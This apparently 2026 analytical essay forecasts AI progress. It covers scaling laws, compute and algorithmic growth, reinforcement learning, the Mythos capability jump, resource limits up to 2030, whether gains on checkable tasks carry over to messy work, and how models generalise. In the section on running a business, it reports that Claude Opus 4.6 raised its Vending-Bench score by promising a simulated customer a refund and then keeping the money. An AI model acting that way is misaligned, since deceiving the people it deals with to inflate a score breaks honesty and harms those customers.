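The value of E is much less certain. This matters for forecasts because E determines how much room for improvement is left, and the two fits' estimates of that room differ by more than a third for a model like Chinchilla. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that researchers also choose the starting values for such fits by rule of thumb.

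### From loss to ability

A small fall in average loss, such as the one from 1.94 to 1.81 with 100 times the computation, can reflect a large improvement on a few hard tokens. Most tokens are easy to predict, and even a small model can finish "the United States of". The hard ones include the result of a calculation, or the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story. If the whole fall came from one token in twenty, the model would give those tokens about twelve times as much probability as before. Real gains are more spread out than that, but a model that is slightly better on average can be far better at the few steps that decide whether an argument works.

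In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist gives a more general reason for taking loss seriously (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He wants companies to compare models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On the formula's figures, Chinchilla's perplexity is about 7, so its predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

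However, no formula gives the loss at which a particular ability appears. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) records that when OpenAI published its figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted this. Ability can also rise while the loss stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A person can therefore accept the scaling law and still doubt that larger models will learn to do a particular job.

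### Larger training runs

The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's records. The highest estimate is for GPT-6 Astra, at 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, about 1,600 times Chinchilla's total. But about half of notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest.

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that the largest models, such as Mythos, could still have used more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic also believes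 it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If Astra's estimate is even roughly right, two companies have reached similar ability with very different amounts of computation.

Progress in pretraining seems to have sped up in 2026, at least at OpenAI. Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Loss depends on the text used to measure it, so these numbers can't be used in Hoffmann's formula. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. For most of that time, OpenAI's progress must have come almost entirely from what it did after pretraining.

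The sudden drop may have a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research arriving at once. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this backlog, together with chips that OpenAI had not yet fully used, could account for most of the change. The philosopher Toby Ord, who studies AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the text sample was small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and the graph may not correct for that.

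### Better methods and better data

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) measures this progress by placing models from different years on a single capability scale and comparing their scores with the computation used to train them. According to Epoch AI's summary of the result, the training computation needed to reach a given capability level fell about sixfold each year.

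If, each year, computation grows 4.3-fold and each operation becomes six times as useful, effective computation grows about 26-fold. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of that growth comes from algorithms. Kaplan goes further and says algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although he calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

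The figure of six is uncertain. An earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023, limited to pretraining, was about three. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16 to 60, based on how much less computation later models needed to match earlier ones between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on its LessWrong version objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Matching an inefficient model with less computation is a real saving, but it is weak evidence of how fast the best methods are improving.

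Much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress is better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 dataset held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers were filtering pages from across the internet, partly with programs that predict which pages will help a model most.

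Together these gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. This is far below sixfold a year partly because the experiment left out everything after pretraining, and partly because its models were small, using at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Patel and Han make a similar point about their own result: they think model research mattered mainly because it stopped very large training runs from breaking down.

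Algorithms and computation are therefore not really separate drivers of progress. Some methods improve results only in large training runs, and researchers need chips to find out which ones.

### Reinforcement learning and its one-time gain

The timing of the 2024 speed-up isn't enough to determine how much of it came from reinforcement learning, because companies also began using more inference compute and written-out reasoning within the same few months, as Epoch AI points out.

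Companies keep their spending on reinforcement learning secret, but at first they could increase it greatly at little extra cost. If it takes up 1% of the computation used to train a model, multiplying it by ten raises the total by 9%. Once it takes up half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times as large. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining by the time of xAI's Grok 4, and that the acceleration might soon stop, having moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The slowdown had not come by November 2026, when METR measured a doubling time of 3.6 months.

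Reinforcement learning is also inefficient. In pretraining, a model learns a little from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only that the final answer was wrong, not where it made the mistake. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning might be a millionth as efficient as pretraining. Developers accept this because it teaches models skills that they can't learn by imitating text.

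The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist attributes the more recent acceleration at Anthropic to reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he argues that each company's pace roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, probably when each began large-scale training in reasoning. Anthropic then overtook OpenAI, so its late doubling looked like a second acceleration of the whole field. This explanation fits the public scores, though they are sparse. It can't explain the drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because that measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

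### The Mythos jump

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the clearest recent case of size making a difference. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index in February, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. At the previous pace of about 16 points a year, that gain would have taken six months.

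The estimated acceleration depends on where the analyst places the break in the trend line. Progress became 1.9 times as fast if the break is at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it is at Opus 4.6. The essay's title uses the higher figure, but that figure rests almost entirely on Mythos.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for Mythos's score. The score might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index. AI might have learned general skills as an agent, or made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Or Anthropic might have trained an unusually large model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large.

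A size increase like that could explain most of the jump. If Anthropic followed Hoffmann's advice and also used five times the data, training took 25 times the computation, which is more than two years of growth at the usual rate. Even with no extra data, training would have taken five times the computation, or about one year's growth.

This would also explain why the next release seemed to return to the old trend. A company can train a new largest model from scratch only every year or two, when it has enough new chips and memory. In between, it improves its existing model, which brings smaller, steadier gains. Anthropic spent two months improving Mythos Preview before announcing its successor, Mythos 5. Wiblin observed that progress over those months had returned to its earlier pace, even though Anthropic's staff were by then using Mythos in their research. He warned that this was only two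 data points, two months apart.

METR's data on Anthropic's unreleased models suggest that the jump does not account for all of the change. A reanalysis in dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's chart also fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one. The best reading of the public data so far is probably that most of the sudden gain came from size, and that something else then sped up progress by less than the jump had suggested.

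### Whether the gains came from costlier answers

If AI were improving mainly because models used more computation on each task, each new ability would cost more to use, and progress might end when running an AI system cost more than paying a person to do the same work.

Drawing on Ord's analyses, Wiblin argued in January 2026 that progress in 2026 and 2027 might be slower than in 2025. More than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from extra thinking time. Going from no thinking time to about a minute had been feasible, but the world did not have enough chips to give every ordinary question ten minutes, let alone a hundred. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a software engineer.

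By July he had largely withdrawn the argument. Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had compared what AI and people cost on METR's tasks. As models became able to complete longer tasks, the cost of getting an AI to succeed stayed at about 3% of the cost of hiring a person. Models were writing hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than several years earlier, but mostly because they were doing bigger jobs, for which people also charge more. The price of each token had also fallen.

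A commenter on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposed checking whether inference costs double faster than the time horizon. A steady 3% means that they have not doubled faster.

Ord's and Woodruff's figures could both be right, because they measure different things. Ord estimated how much of the improvement came from longer thinking, while Woodruff asked whether AI was becoming less affordable compared with people. A model could get most of its ability from longer reasoning and still be cheap. The January argument failed only in its prediction that cost would soon hold AI back. Woodruff's result comes from one benchmark of mostly software tasks, and the cost comparison could be less favourable to AI in other kinds of work.

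If AI costs about 3% as much as a person for the same work, companies could run a model about 30 times as long on an important problem before it cost as much as a person. This would be a one-time gain, and the extra computation would often add little. The low cost also wouldn't increase the supply of chips, and doing twice as much human work at the same 3% would take roughly twice the computation unless chips or methods improved.

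### What could run out

**Data.** Hoffmann's formula implies that a shortage of data would limit the gains from larger models. With only 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.85 (1.69 + 0.163), which is worse than the 1.81 from making both the model and the data ten times as large. At 20 tokens per parameter, a pretraining run of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations would need about 56 trillion tokens, almost twice what Aschenbrenner found in a large web archive after removing duplicates. Each further hundredfold increase in computation would need ten times as much data.

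Developers can train a model on the same text many times, but Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of repetitions work less well than a larger, lower-quality dataset. Developers can also train on text written by models. Patel and Han did not test this synthetic data, but warn that if its benefits are limited, the main source of pretraining progress will stall. Reinforcement learning is less exposed to this problem because the model produces its own attempts, though developers still have to supply useful problems.

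**Electricity.** The first data centre campuses to use one gigawatt for a single AI company, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, were due in 2026. If training computation keeps growing 4.3-fold a year, runs take as long as they do now, and chips do twice as much work per unit of electricity every two years, the power needed for the largest run would triple each year. It would reach about 85 gigawatts by 2030, roughly a sixth of average electricity use in the United States. A company could spread the run over several sites, but the total power needed would be the same.

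**Chips and memory.** The world's supply of AI computation is roughly tripling each year, according to Wiblin, so a company whose use grows 4.3-fold a year needs a growing share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. At these rates, each developer's share would grow about 1.4-fold a year. OpenAI could continue until about 2031 if it were the only one growing this fast, but if all five did, they would need the entire supply by about the end of 2027.

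The supply is growing quickly partly because chipmakers are diverting production from phones, games and other computers. Wiblin expects AI to take a huge fraction of all chips and memory by 2030, leaving little to divert. The number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Shortages are already raising prices. Computation had become about 30% cheaper each year for a decade, but the price of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

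**Money.** The industry is investing perhaps $600 billion in 2026, and Wiblin estimates that it needs about that much revenue every year to earn a good return, because chips wear out or become obsolete. Revenue is growing quickly enough to keep investors interested for now. But if investment grew 2.5-fold a year, as spending on training has, it would reach $23 trillion in 2030, about three quarters of the annual output of the US economy. Investors might pay $1 trillion to train one model if AI were already replacing human labour on a large scale, but they would be much less likely to do so if their main evidence were a scaling law.

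### What would happen to progress after 2030

These limits are likely to take effect at different times, but most of them suggest that growth in computation will slow by around 2030. If AI already used most of the world's advanced chips, further growth would have to come from more factories and better chips. If the number of chip-printing machines grew by 20% a year, and faster chips and adapting chips to AI each gave a 1.3-times improvement a year, computation would roughly double each year.

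That slowdown in computation growth would slow AI more if algorithmic progress slowed too. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, effective computation would grow 12-fold a year instead of 26-fold. If METR's time horizon kept pace with effective computation, it would then double about every 4.7 months, compared with 3.6 now. But researchers need computation to discover better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computation also produces algorithmic progress. If the time horizon's growth slowed in proportion to the growth in computation, the horizon would double about every 7.6 months.

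Even the slower figure is close to the pace from 2019 to 2024, which few people called slow. Progress would slow much more sharply only if investment collapsed or additional computing power stopped producing new abilities. AI that did much of the research itself could speed progress up.

A slowdown would appear first in computation. If the largest training runs only doubled in size each year, ability would probably improve more slowly afterwards. Many companies don't disclose the size of their runs, so outsiders would have to estimate it partly from chip production and data centre construction.

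A few months of flat scores would be weak evidence of a slowdown, since quiet periods between large pretraining runs are normal under the Mythos pattern. It would be stronger evidence if a company trained a model several times larger than its predecessor, on correspondingly more data, and the result landed on the old trend instead of above it. Progress would clearly have slowed if METR's doubling time rose to seven months or more across the leading companies and stayed there through at least one new generation of larger models. An earlier test is OpenAI's pretraining loss, which should soon start falling more slowly if gw is right about the backlog.

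Companies could also slow down on purpose, which might look the same from outside. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on levels of loss they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit could shift progress as well as slow it. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's response, notes that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Anyone watching only the pretraining loss might then think AI had stopped improving, even though its abilities were still growing.

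## Does progress on checkable tasks carry over to messy work?

AI has lately improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a program can grade the answer, but most paid work can't be graded this way. Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The steep trends on benchmarks are a fair guide to what AI will do in offices a year or so later only if skill at coding spreads to messy work.

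### Why training favours checkable tasks

Coding tasks give reinforcement learning fast, detailed feedback. If a program has to pass 50 tests and a model's attempt passes 31, training can reward the partial progress, and thousands of copies of the model can try again within minutes. Wiblin calls this feedback density, and writes that METR and many others have found it the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest.

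Feedback on judgement is sparse and noisy. Suppose a shop manager's pricing rule is right 55% of the time, while a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes about 400 decisions. A coding model can make 400 attempts within minutes, but a manager who changes prices once a month would need 33 years. Profit also depends on the weather and many other decisions, so even when the result is clear, it is uncertain which decision produced it.

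Some researchers conclude that AI will be slow to acquire research taste, the knack of choosing promising problems. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a common version of their argument, which is that even peer review often can't establish how much an idea will matter, that only time can, and that substitutes such as AI judges, human ratings or simulated research worlds won't be enough. The argument is partly right, because a model trained to please a judge learns what the judge likes. But young scientists get the same slow feedback and still develop taste, partly by watching their supervisors and by reading, and language models have also read a lot. Slow feedback is a serious obstacle to one method of training, but that doesn't mean the skill is out of reach.

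Even mathematics is only partly checkable. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a batch of results from an internal model, including computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Proof-checking software catches such an error automatically, but in an ordinary written proof a person has to notice it.

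### Strong and weak spillover

The strong-spillover hypothesis holds that practice on checkable tasks teaches general skills, such as planning, noticing mistakes and trying something else. These skills help with almost any work, so AI's ability at messy tasks should follow its ability at coding after a roughly constant delay. For example, suppose AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is a tenth as long for messy work as for checkable work. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, messy work stays about a year behind.

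Under the weak-spillover hypothesis, training models on coding mostly makes them better at coding. Their performance on messy work improves more slowly, through pretraining and whatever special training companies can devise, so the gap widens. If the horizon for messy tasks doubled only every seven months, a tenfold gap would grow to about thirtyfold within a year.

Both hypotheses predict that AI does worse on messy work today, so a low score on a messy test doesn't tell us which is right. To decide between them, we need to know whether the gap grows. METR's 2025 time-horizon paper found that models did worse on its messier tasks but improved at a similar rate, which favours strong spillover. However, all of those tasks could be scored automatically, so none was very messy.

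### Office files and freelance projects

Work that passes an automatic check can still be far from finished. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real issues from open-source software projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, plus or minus 19 percentage points. Researchers then reviewed some of the submissions by hand and found none good enough to merge as it stood. The sample was small and the model is long out of date, but the design is good because the same agent's work got both an automatic score and a human one.

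OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, moved testing from code to office work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same field compare the AI's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

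That rise was very fast for work that no program can grade, and it is evidence that progress on checkable tasks carries over strongly to messy work. But GDPval's tasks are tidier than they look. The instructions come with the necessary files, and the model produces one finished product. It never has to find out what the client wants or deal with a colleague who sends the wrong spreadsheet.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published a month after GDPval, had a very different result. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. The average project had taken the freelancer about 29 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as no worse than the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

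So in the same autumn, AI was either close to matching professionals or almost useless, depending on the test. The freelance projects were several times longer than GDPval's tasks, and many involved 3D models or video, which agents of the time could hardly inspect, let alone fix. A client also rejects a whole animation for one broken scene, whereas a GDPval grader only picks the better of two documents. The index's low score may therefore have come from a lack of skill with media files as much as from poor judgement. The index also leaves out projects that need a lot of client contact, so it isn't especially messy in that respect. Those first results predate useful coding agents and are best treated as a starting point.

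When Epoch AI tried to automate its own work a year later, even the best models fell short of its standard on every task. This suggests that the difference between preferring a document and finding it acceptable still mattered.

### Running a business

Andon Labs, an AI testing company, has tried to measure how well AI agents manage a business. In its Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, haggle, set prices and deal with late deliveries and complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at launch, finished with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

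Those models had plenty of room to improve, but a later score near $63,000 would not prove that AI can manage a business. A program can calculate a bank balance, so companies can train models on simulations like this one, which turns a messy task into a checkable one. That training might teach real management skill, or it might mainly teach the quirks of the simulator. Opus 4.6 helped its score by promising one simulated customer a refund and then keeping the money, whereas a customer in a real town would tell other people.

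Andon Labs has also put AI managers in charge of a real shop and a real café, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin looked at these and similar experiments in July 2026, including an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and concluded that AI still struggled to run a business. These experiments are much closer to actual work than any simulation. But they are weak evidence about trends, because there is only one shop and one café, no human manager is running an identical café for comparison, and many new cafés lose money under human managers too.

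### METR's judgement tasks

On November 20, 2026, METR published results on work that can't be checked automatically, alongside results on its longer coding tasks. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks relevant to AI research. One is designing a new evaluation for AI systems, which METR's researchers then rate. Another is scoring philosophical arguments, and models did this worse than people.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two accounts of the evaluation-design task that seem to conflict. It states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also gives METR's own milder ratings, in which newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both could be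 true if the bar is lower than usefulness, since a design might be competent without giving METR information it wanted. The harsher verdict might also cover a wider range of models.

METR's ratings are better evidence on spillover than the count of useful designs, because they show a change over time. In a year, models went from clearly failing to roughly passing on a task that depends on taste. That is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of weak spillover, in which judgement barely improves. The ratings don't give a rate of improvement, because nobody knows how far "clearly below" is from "borderline above". The raters also work at one organisation and may share its tastes. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

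Part of the difficulty is that messy work takes longer to evaluate. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it. METR used a few tasks of its own, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning. But it based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. A program can produce hundreds of benchmark scores, but a person has to read each research report. As a result, even careful evaluators know much more about AI's checkable abilities than about its other abilities.

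InnovationEval tests whether AI can automate AI research and development. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports that early evidence from the test suggests it cannot yet, which is consistent with METR's low marks for judgement.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has the largest dataset on tasks that somebody needed done. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers the jobs that the company's researchers give to coding agents. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

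Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models, according to *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of … research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents did worst at a kind of programming, so the results don't divide simply into coding and judgement. Perhaps a training run that is going wrong usually shows obvious symptoms, while inference code has to be fast, correct and compatible with a large system that other people keep changing. If so, the subject of a task is a poor guide to how messy it is.

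An earlier report with the same main title, from September, describes how OpenAI had been measuring success. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded in each session, and the analysis left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. This probably overstates the agents' success rate, because outcomes are most often uncertain in messy work. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. That direction is evidently important, since researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

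The data hardly cover the messiest work. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their edge in ideas.

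#### Whether the tasks got harder

People change what they delegate as agents improve, and this can hide progress. In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 80% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones in spring. 70% of requests are easy, so its overall success rate is 65%. By autumn, it completes 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, but its users have noticed the improvement and now only 40% of their requests are easy. The overall rate has dropped to 60%, although the agent improved on both kinds of request.

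Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which suggests that its success rates understate the improvement. The Rundown AI points out that researchers may also have gotten better at choosing what to delegate, in which case some of the rise from 23% to 46% would reflect their choices rather than better models. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between these two effects.

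#### Two different trends in the same data

The published success rates allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal time horizons. The estimates in the table come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to those rates, assuming the two groups of tasks are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
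| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are less certain because they require extrapolating the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table, and a small change in either success rate would shift them.

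### Naam's comparison

Naam, who writes about technology trends, used the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to criticize the best-known charts of AI progress. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons at 80% success. For the models OpenAI's staff were using, the converted figure was 33 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's data, and for Google's it was 41 times. The same comparisons using AI 2027, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates its own research, gave ratios of 111 and 114.

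He also compared the companies' data with the best model available anywhere on September 1, which had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The table's figure of 16 minutes, which comes from a cruder method, is reasonably close.

Naam attributes the gap to selection bias in benchmarks. Test makers need tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, so they leave out most of the mess of real work, even in computer science. He adds that the gap is widening, because from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than projected in the charts. The widening matters more than the gap itself. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at METR's current pace. People who expect AGI by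 2028 would have to revise their dates, but a constant gap would still be consistent with strong spillover, whereas a growing one is what we would expect if spillover were weak.

#### Replies to Naam

His article lists three objections. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the ideal measure. Converting index points to hours does add error, and METR's own horizon estimates for the strongest models were unreliable for much of 2026. But the index has been rising by roughly five points for each doubling of the horizon, so the conversion would have to be wrong by more than 25 points, or over a year and a half of progress, to explain a 33-fold gap.

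A larger problem is that METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to the code. On METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. OpenAI's estimates of human time may be closer to what its own researchers would need. If so, part of Naam's gap comes from comparing a newcomer's hours with an expert's, and correcting for this would shrink a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold.

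Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could explain why the gap is 133-fold against the best model anywhere and only 33-fold against OpenAI's own models, but not the 33-fold gap itself, because that comparison already matches the models. Outsiders can't check how well Anthropic's models do its staff's messy work, because the company has published less than OpenAI. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's October assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but Naam calls them irresponsible.

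The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that lies in somebody else's system, or to get a result that the data don't support. Such requests make a high success rate much harder to reach. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length, so it has no 80% horizon.

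Impossible tasks might also explain why the 80% horizon barely moved. If 15% of OpenAI's requests were impossible in both months, the same curve puts the 80% horizon on the possible ones at about 17 minutes in March and 34 minutes in October, a doubling in about seven months. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real percentage. Some of these failures still matter to an employer, because an agent should report that a task can't be done, as a good colleague would, instead of spending all night on it.

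Naam is right that METR's chart doesn't show how long a job an agent can reliably do in a company. An agent that can complete a day's work on METR's tasks may be dependable for only a quarter of an hour on its user's own work. His claim that this gap is growing is much weaker. It relies on four or five months of data, at the success rate most sensitive to impossible requests, when the tasks were probably getting harder.

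### Data that would show whether the gap is closing

OpenAI could answer much of this with data it may already have. It could take a random sample of the requests its researchers made in March 2026, restore the files as they were, and run each new model on the same requests. The results would then not be affected by researchers delegating harder tasks over time. The researchers who made the requests would judge the work without knowing which model did it, and they would include the cases the classifier had labeled uncertain. People would also attempt some of the tasks, to show how long they take an insider and how many are impossible. The company would have to keep later solutions to these tasks out of its training data, because the newest models might otherwise have memorized them.

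METR could test research taste by mixing AI-designed evaluations with some by its own staff, hiding who designed each one, and counting how many of each kind its researchers were still using a year later. That would be slow and yield perhaps a few dozen data points. The café experiments would be more informative if several human managers started with the same budget on the same kind of street.

Until then, the 50% horizons are the most useful numbers to watch. The best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks, while OpenAI's agents reach a little over two hours on the work its researchers delegate, about a twelvefold gap. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and OpenAI's every five, the gap will be about 24-fold by the end of 2027. If it is still near twelvefold then, the horizon for messy work is growing as fast as the one for coding, about a year behind.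 A much wider gap on a fixed set of tasks would mean that forecasts for most office jobs should use a slower trend than the one METR measures.

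## Do the models generalise, or recombine what they have seen?

AI may struggle with messy work because so little of that work resembles the training data. Technical sceptics such as Marcus predict that even the largest models will break down on problems far from their training data. A year ago there was little good evidence either way. Since then AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but it has also made mistakes when counting coffee mugs.

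### What counts as a new problem

A model generalises when it does well on examples it didn't train on. In the easier case, the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, like more photos from the same camera. Generalising outside the training data means doing well on examples that differ systematically from those in training. Marcus's small networks of the 1990s failed at this when they were trained only on even numbers and then tested on copying odd ones.

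Marcus knew exactly what his networks were trained on, but the training data of frontier models is vast, and AI companies keep it secret. If a model solves a logic puzzle about five sailors and a parrot, it may have worked out the answer, or it may have trained on the same puzzle about five monks and a goat. Even an employee who searched the data for the puzzle could miss the earlier version because it uses different words.

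Testers can partly get around this by inventing puzzles with new rules, changing one detail of a famous question, or setting a problem that nobody has ever solved. None of these methods rules out that a model is recombining familiar pieces in an unfamiliar way, but people solve most problems like that too.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* tried to control difficulty directly by giving models puzzles that could be enlarged one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The study compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without reasoning first.

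On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but neither kind solved the large ones. The rules are the same for any number of disks, so a solver that understood them should be able to keep going as disks are added. The failure on large puzzles therefore looked like evidence that the models had never understood the rules.

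*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published the same month and written mostly by Claude Opus, objected that the experiment counted running out of space as a failure to reason. A tower of N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so fifteen disks take 32,767, too many for the models to write out in one answer. Some of the puzzles also had no solution, and the scoring program marked the models wrong for not finding one. The reply suggested accepting other kinds of answer, such as a short program that prints the moves, to separate knowing the method from carrying it out.

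The complaint about impossible puzzles is clearly right. The objection about output limits is weaker, because a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes only 1,023 moves, and a model that fails at that size has made a real mistake. But the mistake is in carrying out a long procedure, which people also get wrong, and it is little evidence about whether a model can handle a new kind of problem.

### The ARC-AGI series

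Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to make memorised knowledge as useless as possible. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as reflecting a shape or filling in enclosed areas, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the player has to apply the same rule to a new grid. For five years, making models larger hardly improved scores, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76%. A harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and reasoning models soon made rapid progress on that too.

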